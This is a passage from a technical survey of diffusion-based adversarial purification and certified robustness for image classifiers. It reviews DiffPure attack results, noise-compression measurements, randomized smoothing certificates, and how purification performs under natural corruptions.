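The original DiffPure experiments came close to this test by changing only the sampler. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 70.64% with the random reverse process and 39.86% with its deterministic counterpart, while clean accuracy was similar (89.02% and 90.79%). The DiffPure paper suggested that the deterministic version was easier to attack because it contained less randomness. But another random sampler in the same paper, which used the score for clean images at every step, reached only 38.54%, so randomness was evidently not enough without a suitable denoiser.

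The 31-point gap is probably much too large, because both figures come from the adjoint gradients that later work found too weak. With Lee and Kim's better gradients, the gap at the same noise level was about eight points. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47.27% for random sampling and 42.19% for deterministic sampling, and almost no difference against $\ell_2$ attacks. The random reverse steps therefore seem to add five to eight points. But the deterministic sampler also starts from randomly noised input, so this comparison removes only part of the randomness.

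In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied the share of the noise that the sampler replaces at each step. Robust accuracy rose steadily from its lowest point with no replacement (DDIM) to its highest with complete replacement, and the usual DDPM sampler fell roughly in the middle. In *Purify++*, Zhang and colleagues instead found a peak at three quarters of the standard sampler's randomness. Robust accuracy at that peak was 93.36%, so far above DiffPure's results under accurate gradients that the attack was probably weak, and the position of the peak may not mean much.

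Extra fresh noise also changes the denoising. At every step, the network splits the noisy image into an estimate of the clean image and an estimate of the noise. These add up to exactly the noisy image, so any part of the perturbation missing from the clean estimate must be in the noise estimate. A deterministic sampler carries both estimates into the next step, but replacing the noise estimate entirely with fresh noise removes whatever part of the attack it contains. More randomness may therefore remove more of the perturbation as well as make the purifier harder to predict.

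### Attacks that know the noise

Liu and colleagues attacked a DiffPure-style purifier that used the DDPM sampler, on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at a noise level of 100 steps. The attacker always knew the weights of both networks, but knew more of the noise in some attacks than in others.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added to the input | 45.41% |
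| Noise added during the reverse process | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

With this many images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so knowing only the noise added to the input may not have helped the attacker at all. An attacker who knew both kinds of noise removed almost two thirds of the purifier's robustness. With the deterministic sampler, the noise added to the input is the only randomness, and an attacker who knew it removed nearly all of the robustness.

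Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mostly evade the attacker's best directions and are weak at removing perturbations. That seems broadly right for the standard sampler, but 16.80% is well above the 0% of the classifier alone, so denoising must account for some of the robustness.

Liu and Wei ran a similar test with 1,000 images. Robust accuracy was 71.9% when the noise varied and 23.7% when the attack and the final test used the same random seeds. The drop looks larger than it is because the 71.9% comes from an attack that did not average its gradients. Averaging over 15 draws gave 59.3%, which is still higher than the accuracy found with stronger attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. Exact gradients took too much compute there, so Liu and Wei used BPDA, and a better attack would probably lower the 29.5% further.

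Knowing the noise seems to help so much because the perturbation an attack finds depends on the particular noise draws. Liu and Wei computed attacks on the same images under two different sets of draws and found that the perturbations were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Robust accuracy was 77.4% when attacks computed for one set of draws were tested on another. Averaging the gradient over many draws raised the correlation with the known-noise attack only to 0.17.

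They explain this with a simple geometric model in which a classifier has a few weak directions around each image. A perturbation succeeds when its component along one of these directions passes a threshold. They tested the model on 1,000 images with an ordinary classifier by gradually rotating each perturbation from a random direction to the attack direction without changing its length. Accuracy usually dropped abruptly over a narrow range of angles, as the model predicts. A perturbation with a correlation of 0.17 has only 17% of its length along the weak direction, so it often falls short of the threshold.

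The shape of the classifier's loss fits this account. Liu and colleagues found that the loss rose steeply in the direction of the known-noise attack and much less in the direction of the averaged attack. In an adversarially trained network, the loss tends to stay fairly flat in every direction.

### How purification compresses perturbations

As reported earlier, purified images end up further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. This seems hard to square with the robustness that survives when the noise is known. Liu and Wei resolve the puzzle by comparing the purified attacked image with the purified clean image, using the same noise for both. If $f_\xi$ is the purifier with its random draws fixed at $\xi$, they define the compression rate for a perturbation $\eta$ as

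$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta)-f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

At a rate of 1, purification doesn't change the size of the difference between the two inputs. At the usual noise level on CIFAR-10, the average rate for DDPM was 0.231, so purification shrank the difference to less than a quarter of its size on average. The purified clean image $f_\xi(x)$, which Liu and Wei call the anchor point, is far from the original because the noise replaced many of its details. Purification therefore moves an attacked image away from the original and close to the anchor.

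The output depends far more on the noise than on the perturbation. Liu and Wei purified a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image, with an average radius of 1.00. With fixed noise, the radius shrank to 0.24. With varying noise, it grew to 3.28, and purifying a single image repeatedly gave almost the same spread. The final distance from the original also hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. It was 3.6 for random perturbations of length 1 and 3.8 for length 4.

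A compression rate of 0.231 shrinks a change of 8 colour levels to a little under 2, which an ordinary classifier can withstand on some images. Liu and Wei used this to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand around each anchor, then counted the images on which the compressed attack would be smaller than that.

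| Sampler at step 100 | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured with known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, with no noise added to the input | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good for CIFAR-10, where measured robustness follows a single curve across samplers and noise levels. With DDPM, raising the noise level from step 10 to step 150 lowered the rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised known-noise robustness from 0.1% to 35.3%. The ImageNet evidence is less encouraging, because the prediction for DDPM was 42.2% but the BPDA attack with fixed noise had already reduced robust accuracy to 29.5%. Clean accuracy differs by about five points between the two experiments, so the setups may not match exactly.

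Nearly all of the compression comes from the reverse process, since the forward process shrinks the perturbation by only about 5% at step 100. During the reverse process, the score moves neighbouring images towards the same probable images, which reduces the differences between them. For a coordinate that is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in clean data, a small step of size $h$ along the score multiplies a difference by $1-h/s^2$. Differences therefore shrink fastest along directions that hardly vary in clean images. This is why the ideal denoiser in the two-coordinate example nearly erased a change in fine detail but kept most of a shift in brightness.

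An average rate can hide directions in which the denoiser expands differences, such as the class coordinate. For two equally common classes at +1 and −1, the ideal one-step output is $\tanh(c/\sigma^2)$, where $c$ is the noisy coordinate. When $c$ is close to zero, the denoiser multiplies small differences by $1/\sigma^2$, which is 16 at $\sigma=0.25$. If the noise has pushed an image close to the boundary between classes, an attacker who knows this needs only a small change to push it across. Liu and Wei estimate the rate from random perturbations, so they probably miss some of these changes, which could explain why two of their three CIFAR-10 predictions are too high.

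### Robustness without randomness

If denoising alone can protect a classifier, a purifier that uses no randomness should be able to protect it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Keep It Real* with learned image-compression models, which reduce a photograph to a small file and then reconstruct it. The models are deterministic, so the attacker can reproduce exactly what the defence will do.

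Some of these models can be set to produce more realistic reconstructions, for example by generating leaf texture that the compressed file did not preserve. On ImageNet at 4/255, the more realistic setting raised a standard ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 26.68% to 39.00% with one model (MRIC) and from 16.30% to 34.50% with another (CRDR). JPEG compression, which does not generate detail, gave 5.19%.

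Räber and colleagues also replaced the compression model's gradient with that of a separate network trained to imitate it, in case the original gradient was misleading. Realistic models still did better, and they argue that gradient masking (gradients that give an attacker little useful information) does not explain the result. This is decent evidence that a purifier can work without being random. But their attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, and they tested MRIC, which has the best score, only against the direct gradient attack. DiffPure's early results also looked strong until others attacked it with more computation.

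Training can also improve the denoising itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on perturbations computed to fool a classifier. They first replaced each perturbation's values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, so that it resembled the noise a diffusion model is normally trained on. Under a 200-step attack with 20 draws per step, fine-tuning raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. Fine-tuned models also did better when the attacker knew all the noise, so the gain can't come only from unpredictability. The drawback is that, unlike ordinary purification, this method trains the diffusion model on attacked images.

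### Response maps

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) studies purification more directly, using response maps to show which parts of an image still respond to a perturbation. The researchers averaged a purifier's output over ten runs, then randomly shifted every colour value up or down by 16 levels and averaged ten more runs. They repeated this with five random patterns and compared each result with the unperturbed average.

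A location counts as purified if none of the five responses exceeds 2 levels. It counts as smooth if all five exceed 2 levels in the same direction, even though the added change went up in some patterns and down in others. Every other location counts as sensitive, so an attacker may still be able to use it.

Many locations were smooth but fewer were purified, so the purifiers seldom restored the original response. More often they replaced it with a consistent shift that did not depend on the direction of the perturbation. The anchor points found by Liu and Wei would produce a similar pattern, because with fixed noise the purifier moved different altered copies of an image in nearly the same direction (correlation 0.93). The maps also show that diffusion purifiers make structured changes to clean images, while simple filters leave them mostly unchanged.

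However, the maps for diffusion purifiers may exaggerate the smoothing. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements, the purifier's own noise changes a typical colour value by about 15 levels between runs. An average of ten runs is therefore still off by nearly 5 levels, more than twice the threshold. All five responses share a baseline, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction. If the test images vary as much as CIFAR-10 images do, about one location in six would count as smooth even if the perturbation had no effect on the purifier's output. Deterministic purifiers such as JPEG compression do not have this problem.

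### Is relying on secret noise a defect?

Liu and Wei consider robustness that depends on unknown noise to be gradient masking. They think a small perturbation that fools the purifier usually exists for any given noise draw, but the attacker fails to find it. They recommend purifiers that compress strongly, have high clean accuracy, and would stay robust without randomness.

There are practical reasons to agree. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and Liu and colleagues note that an attacker who learns it can reproduce the noise. Fixing the seed to make results repeatable would make this easy. An attacker who can resubmit the same image also gets new noise each time and, as the worst-case tests showed, needs the defense to fail only once.

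The case for randomness is that an attacker can't compute the best perturbation for fresh noise that the system draws from a secure source after the image arrives. The attacker has to look for the perturbation most likely to work on an unseen draw, which is why the attack averages the gradient over many draws. The low correlation between the averaged attack and the known-noise attack then reflects a real difficulty for the attacker, provided the search ran long enough. Li and colleagues' search probably did, since doubling its steps or draws barely changed the result.

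Liu and colleagues also tested whether the noise has to be secret. They gave the attacker 128 complete sets of noise and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one aimed at a single known set. They infer that no single direction works well for every set, so an attacker who knows all the sets still can't exploit them together.

That suggests averaging justifies the noise better than secrecy does. DiffPure kept most of its robustness in Du and colleagues' fifty-draw test. Another fifty draws would usually give the same answer, so an attacker would gain little by knowing which fifty the system used. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish a single fixed draw, which gives a classifier whose loss can be steep, from the average over many draws, which may be much smoother. Randomized smoothing relies on such an average.

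This argument fails if one perturbation works on most draws. The smooth, low-frequency changes that Kassis and colleagues tested did, defeating even a majority vote, though under a different limit on the size of the change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a similar weakness at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. The researchers computed perturbations on a simplified purifier with three deterministic denoising steps, averaging over five draws, and then tested them on other purifiers in front of the same classifier. The perturbed images fooled the classifier behind DiffPure 63.6% of the time, although the attack never used DiffPure's gradients or noise.

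Liu and colleagues tried adding more randomness by inserting extra noisy correction steps into the reverse process. Preliminary results showed better robustness and slightly lower clean accuracy. They also argue that noisy gradients make attacks require much more compute, and report that a strong attack on 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight graphics cards. That is about 1.3 hours per image on one card, which adds up to a lot of compute for a researcher testing a whole dataset but is little for someone trying to get one picture past a filter.

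How much the noise helps therefore depends on who controls it. For an online service that draws new noise for each image and limits repeated attempts, the usual figure of about 46% is a reasonable estimate against ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. If the purifier runs on the attacker's own device, the attacker may be able to read or set the random numbers, and the 17% to 24% measured with known noise is more realistic.

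## Certified robustness from one denoising step

Every robust accuracy reported so far comes from an attack, so a better attack could lower it. A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for one input stays the same under every change up to a stated size, called the radius, however much the attacker knows. DiffPure does not provide a certificate, but a closely related method does. It denoises thousands of noisy copies of the input, each in a single step, and takes a vote over the resulting predictions.

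### Randomized smoothing

The proof comes from randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work uses. From a base classifier $f$, they build a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often when the input carries Gaussian noise:

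$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P(f(x+\epsilon)=c),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Papers on certified robustness usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so $\sigma=0.5$ in this section is the same noise level as $\sigma=1$ in the earlier tables, which use a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies of a photograph "horse". An attacker who shifts the photograph by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so if "horse" covers nearly all of the old cloud, it must cover a good part of the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out how small that part could be. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the photograph, with "horse" on the near side. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$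 is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies. After the attack, the share of "horse" answers is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which exceeds one half as long as the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. With two classes, no formula that uses only $p$ can certify a larger radius, because for any longer $\delta$ there is some classifier with the same $p$ whose vote would change.

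A neural network's exact $p$ is out of reach, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Classify a much larger fresh set, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p$ from the count, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true value is lower.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

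If 9,000 of 10,000 copies are classified as "horse", the lower bound on that label's probability is about 0.890, so the certified radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 that the observed 90% would give. The number of copies also caps the radius, because rare exceptions remain possible even if every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest radius at $\sigma=0.5$ |
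|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. An ordinary classifier gives low certified accuracy because it was not trained on heavy noise, so its predictions on noisy copies are unreliable and $p$ is low. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Each noise level needed its own training run.

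### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier removes the need to train the classifier on noise. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with purpose-built denoisers and certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues instead used an existing diffusion model and called the method diffusion denoised smoothing. For each noisy copy, the method finds the timestep whose noise matches $\sigma$, scales the copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ so that it resembles the diffusion model's training inputs, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. An off-the-shelf classifier then labels the estimate. In the proof, $f$ is the denoiser and classifier together.

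The ImageNet classifier was a BEiT model with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, and the diffusion model was publicly available. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result by any method. On CIFAR-10 it was 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0.

In the table of ImageNet results, the advantage shrinks as the radius grows. The second row takes the best figure at each radius from several methods that train the classifier to handle noise.

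| ImageNet certified accuracy (%) at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Best noise-trained classifiers before mid-2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. The smoothed BEiT model's clean accuracy was 82.8% at $\sigma=0.25$, 77.1% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 60.0% at $\sigma=1$. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at the highest noise level the diffusion model fills in content from the wrong class.

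Part of the gain comes from the classifiers, which were pretrained on a much larger image collection. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, below the 60.4% that the best noise-trained network reached without extra data. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%. Fine-tuning takes little training compared with building either model, but the classifier is then no longer frozen.

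### Why one step beat many

Certification repeats every denoising step at least 10,000 times, so using a single step saves the most compute. One step was also more accurate than the standard random sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step and tends to invent details. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) found a related advantage when using one-step outputs as training images. At high noise levels, denoising sometimes changed an image's class, and some versions of a dog image came out looking like buildings. These outputs were also visibly poor in quality, so a classifier could learn to be less confident about them. A multi-step sampler can return a sharp image of a building, without the poor quality that would help the classifier learn to be less confident.

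Carlini and colleagues also asked why a diffusion model would beat a denoiser trained for a single noise level, given that both make one pass. They trained seven denoisers on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured a frozen classifier's accuracy on their outputs. At $\sigma=0.5$, accuracy was 60.1% with a network trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with a standard diffusion model trained on the full range. The specialised networks were worse at all three test levels, which is surprising because they had trained on exactly the noise they were tested on. They also did poorly at other noise levels. The network trained at $\sigma=0.25$ gave 16.2% accuracy on images noised at 0.5.

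The deterministic multi-step sampler mentioned earlier gave higher accuracy than one-step denoising at every noise level, with the largest gains under heavy noise. At $\sigma=1$ it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, and the stronger vision transformer's from 50.8% to 54.0%. These are accuracies on noised and denoised images, not certified accuracies. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with this sampler, at 35 network calls per copy and 100,000 copies, would take 3.5 million calls.

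DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, also needs a lot of computation because it takes a majority vote for each noisy copy before the smoothing vote. It runs a shortened 10-step reverse process 40 times on each copy, classifies all 40 results, and passes on the majority label. The smoothing theorem still applies because it allows the base classifier $f$ to be random. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy with this inner vote but lowered it without the vote.

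DensePure certified 77.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 67.0% at 1.0 and 25.8% at 3.0. When Xiao and colleagues ran the one-step method themselves, it certified 74.0%, 59.8% and 19.0%, so by their measurements the inner vote added about four to seven points. The gain on CIFAR-10 is less clear. DensePure certified 64.6% at radius 0.5, which is more than eight points above Xiao and colleagues' run of the one-step method but less than two points above the 63.0% that Carlini and colleagues had published for it.

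### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to adapt the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that errors in the network's noise estimate carry over into the one-step output, so the classifier sees images unlike those in its training set. They search for noise patterns that make these errors as harmful as possible and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 56% at 1.5 and 29% at 3.0, compared with 62%, 54%, 40% and 13% for the frozen classifier in their own run.

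Those figures come from 100 test images, so each has a standard error of up to 5 points. The comparison at small radii also somewhat favors the new method, because the tests used only $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, and Carlini and colleagues got their best result at radius 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$. The gain at large radii is harder to dismiss, since certified accuracy at radius 3 more than doubles.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level vary from image to image. Doing this naively breaks the proof, because an attacker's change to the image might also change its noise level. The method therefore uses a second smoothed network to choose the level and certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and their chances of error add up.

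With a fine-tuned classifier, their system reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beat the best earlier variable-noise method at the first two radii. But in the same experiments, the frozen one-step method scored 64.4% and 52.4% at those radii with a fixed $\sigma=0.5$, and 24.0% at radius 2.0 with $\sigma=1$. So a developer who knows which radius matters would do better with a fixed noise level. Choosing the level per image is useful when one system has to cover both small and large radii, since the fixed method certifies nothing at radius 2.0 with $\sigma=0.5$.

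The reruns also show that the baseline is uncertain. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, four evaluations of the frozen one-step method give certified accuracies of 52.4%, 54%, 54.3% and 59.8%. They used different test images and sometimes different classifiers. A difference of two or three points between methods in this literature probably means little.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, certify a guided purifier, which starts from pure noise and uses the input to steer every denoising step. They treat each step as a noisy observation of the input and bound the combined effect of all the steps using the mathematics of differential privacy, which limits how much a noisy computation can reveal about its input. One version improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet. Guidance was a weakness in the purifiers that Kassis and colleagues attacked,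 but this work shows that a guided process can be certified, provided that the input enters only through noise of known strength.

### What a certificate costs

A one-step ImageNet certificate takes 10,000 calls to the diffusion model and 10,000 to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each input, which takes about two minutes at their speed of 825 images per second. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image with batches of 32. If that is the time for each noisy copy, one certificate takes about four hours on one graphics card, and if it is the time for a whole batch, about eight minutes. DensePure makes 400 denoising calls per copy, or four million for 10,000 copies. Even without a denoiser, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

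Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure needs only enough noisy copies to tell the top label from the runner-up, and with 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. It abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. A deployed system could therefore use 100 copies for ordinary traffic, but the only evidence of its answers' robustness would then come from tests on other images.

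Some recent methods avoid the repeated calls. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the noisy copies with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network around the input. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and argue that their certificate remains valid. But the approximation assumes small noise, and on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, noise at $\sigma=0.25$ has a Euclidean length of about 97. A network is unlikely to be linear over that distance, so the certificate depends on an assumption about the network that ordinary smoothing does not make.

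Another drawback is the remaining 0.1% chance of error. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper on networks with deterministic certificates, treats it as disqualifying for security-critical uses and also criticizes smoothing for the number of calls it requires. Ruling out smoothing over this chance of error seems too strict for most purposes, since a classifier's mistakes on a fifth of clean photographs matter more than one false certificate in a thousand. A developer can also reduce the chance of error by using more copies.

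### How small the certified changes are

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 colour values. A change of Euclidean length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a third of a level out of 255, which is less than the rounding in an ordinary image file. The usual ImageNet attack budget lets every value change by up to 4/255, which allows a total change of length about 6. At $\sigma=1$ with 10,000 copies, the largest radius the procedure can return is 3.2, so none of the certificates above covers that budget for any image.

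A certificate is more useful against changes concentrated in a few colour values. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 covers changing one value by the full 255 levels, a hundred values by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8 levels each.

The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets are closer together on CIFAR-10 because its images are smaller. A change of 8 levels to every value has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so a certificate at radius 1.75 covers the entire usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. Sun, Mao and Vechev ran the one-step method at $\sigma=1$ and got 7.3% certified accuracy at that radius. DiffPure keeps about 46% accuracy against known attacks at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. Nobody has proved whether attacks exist for the images that account for this gap.

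The gap is so large because the smoothing proof does not use the diffusion model's prior. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure usually adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale. At that level, smoothing could certify a radius of only 0.65, even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label. The attack is ten standard deviations long, too large for the noise to hide, so the protection has to come from the prior.

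The gap is much narrower for $\ell_2$ attacks of length 0.5. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 63% to 65%, while DiffPure's measured accuracy under strong attacks is 70% to 79%. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and purifiers differ.

### A constant answer and a correct one

Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "assumes nothing about f", so it holds even if the denoiser is badly trained, the classifier is poor, and the input is unlike anything in either training set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same bound, which depends only on $p$ and the size of the change, not on the model's architecture or the input. Within the radius, even an attacker who knows the weights of both networks and can compute exact gradients cannot change the result of the exact vote. The proof therefore does not use the four premises of purification, but they do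 affect how large $p$ is and whether the winning label is correct.

The proof can be this general because it guarantees only that the answer is constant within the radius, not that it is correct. A program that always returns "horse" has $p=1$ everywhere. Smoothing would give it the largest radius the number of copies allows on every image, but on CIFAR-10 nine out of ten of its certified answers would be wrong.

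Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, which requires labelled test images. For a new photograph, the system returns a label and a radius, but neither shows whether the label is correct. The 71.1% is an estimate for photographs like those in the ImageNet test set, and the theorem does not extend it to others.

A certificate for a clear photograph of a horse does not cover the same scene in thick fog, because weather changes an image far more than these radii allow. Even brightening a 224 by 224 photograph by 10 levels is a change of length 15. The foggy photograph can get its own certificate, centred on itself. If the denoiser and classifier label 99% of its noisy copies "seashore", then at $\sigma=0.5$ the system certifies "seashore" with a radius of 1.16, and no change within that radius can restore the right answer. If the copies divide into 40% "horse",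 35% "cow" and the rest other labels, no label has a majority and the system declines to certify.

An attacker can deliberately cause this second outcome. Suppose 90% of an image's noisy copies get the right label at $\sigma=0.5$, which gives a radius of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.6 could reduce that share to 53%. The theorem guarantees that the exact vote is still right, but a system that draws 100 copies can't distinguish 53% from an even split at the usual confidence level, so it will nearly always abstain. Cohen and colleagues mention this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear margin.

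In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, counting a wrong answer as a radius of zero. High-frequency corruptions such as sensor noise and JPEG artefacts did relatively little harm. Under corruptions that vary slowly across the image, such as fog, frost and low contrast, the average radius fell by up to 54% at the highest severity. Other robust classifiers remained highly accurate on the same images, so the images were still recognisable.

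Sun, Mehra and colleagues conclude that the guarantees are not ready for real-world use. In their experiments, the classifier's answer for each corrupted image was still constant within the certified radius, up to the 0.1% chance of error, but the answers were more often wrong or the radii smaller. They tested classifiers trained on noisy images, without a diffusion model in front, so the size of the drop may not carry over to diffusion denoised smoothing. That method relies on the same theorem, so it also guarantees only that the answer is constant, not that it is correct.

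DensePure's published accuracies rely on the smoothing theorem rather than on Xiao and colleagues' condition, given earlier, for a purified image to get the right label. That condition is closer to what a user wants to know, but nobody can check it for a particular photograph.

A developer who assumes a limit on the shift in advance can get a guarantee about accuracy itself. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) randomises the input in a similar way, then bounds how much accuracy can fall between the original collection of images and a shifted one. The bound covers a whole population of inputs instead of one image at a time. It depends on the Wasserstein distance between the collections, which is the smallest average change that would turn one into the other. To use the bound, a developer has to choose a measure of change suited to the shift and know how large the shift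 will be, and both are usually unknown for weather or a new camera.

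## Natural corruptions and changes of style

Fog and camera shake change a photograph far more than any certified radius allows, so only experiments can show whether purification helps with them. In the first experiments, Gao and colleagues applied the DiffPure procedure to ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with noise up to step 150 of 1,000, and accuracy fell for all five classifiers they tried. ResNet-50 dropped from 18.7% to 16.8%, Swin-T from 33.1% to 24.8%, and ConvNeXt-B, the strongest of the five, from 45.6% to 32.7%. The drops were larger on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten other corruptions selected to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, with Swin-T falling from 44.2% to 28.5%.

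Nobody designed these corruptions to steer the denoiser, so the failure must come from the other premises. The effect also varies widely between corruptions, which the average doesn't show. Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-50 on 500 images of each type in *SteeringTTA*. Plain purification lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 1.6% on fog and from 12.0% to 2.0% on defocus blur. Accuracy stayed at 43.2% on JPEG compression and rose from 14.6% to 18.6% on elastic distortion, which warps the picture locally.

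### Why smooth damage survives the noise

DiffPure's noise on ImageNet is too weak to hide fog that lightens part of a 256 by 256 photograph by 0.3 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 38 levels out of 255. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.52 per colour value. It is independent across pixels, while the fog changes neighbouring pixels together. Averaged over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.016, but the fog's shift is still 0.3. Hiding the fog in that block would take noise with a standard deviation of nearly 10. The class of a typical ImageNet photograph already changes near step 500, where $\sigma$ is about 3.4, well before the noise is strong enough to hide the fog.

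The prior helps little with changes in brightness or haze, because real photographs vary a lot in both, as the brightness coordinate does in the worked example. Gao and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model treats foggy or snowy pictures as natural because ImageNet contains some, in which case it would tend to leave the fog or snow in place.

This explains why fog survives purification, but not why accuracy falls so far below the untouched level. A likely reason is that fog and low contrast also weaken the evidence for the label. If the contrast falls to a fifth, every edge is a fifth as strong, and noise with $\sigma=0.52$ destroys as much information as noise with $\sigma=2.6$ would in the clear photograph, which is close to the level at which the class changes. Blur has a similar effect on fine edges. A noise level that is safe for clear pictures can therefore be far too high for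 damaged ones.

Plain purification also failed on Gaussian noise, which a denoiser should be able to remove. In Yu and colleagues' test, accuracy was 5.2% before purification and 5.0% after. The diffusion network needs the noise level as an input, and the purifier supplies only the level of the noise it added. If the photograph already contains sensor noise with $\sigma=0.6$ and the purifier adds 0.52, the total is about 0.79. The network removes noise as if the level were 0.52 and probably keeps much of the rest as texture. If the purifier added noise up to step 500 instead, the same sensor noise would raise the total by less than 2% and the mismatch would hardly matter, but that much added noise could change the image's class.

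### Diffusion-driven adaptation

Gao and colleagues designed diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) to allow heavier noise without losing the class. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the input, as DiffPure does.
2. Take one ordinary random denoising step.
3. Compute the one-step estimate of the clean image. Blur both this estimate and the original input, then nudge the picture in the direction that makes the two blurred versions more alike.
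4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.
5. Classify the original input and the cleaned picture separately, average the two sets of class probabilities, and return the most probable class.

Step 3 is a form of guidance:

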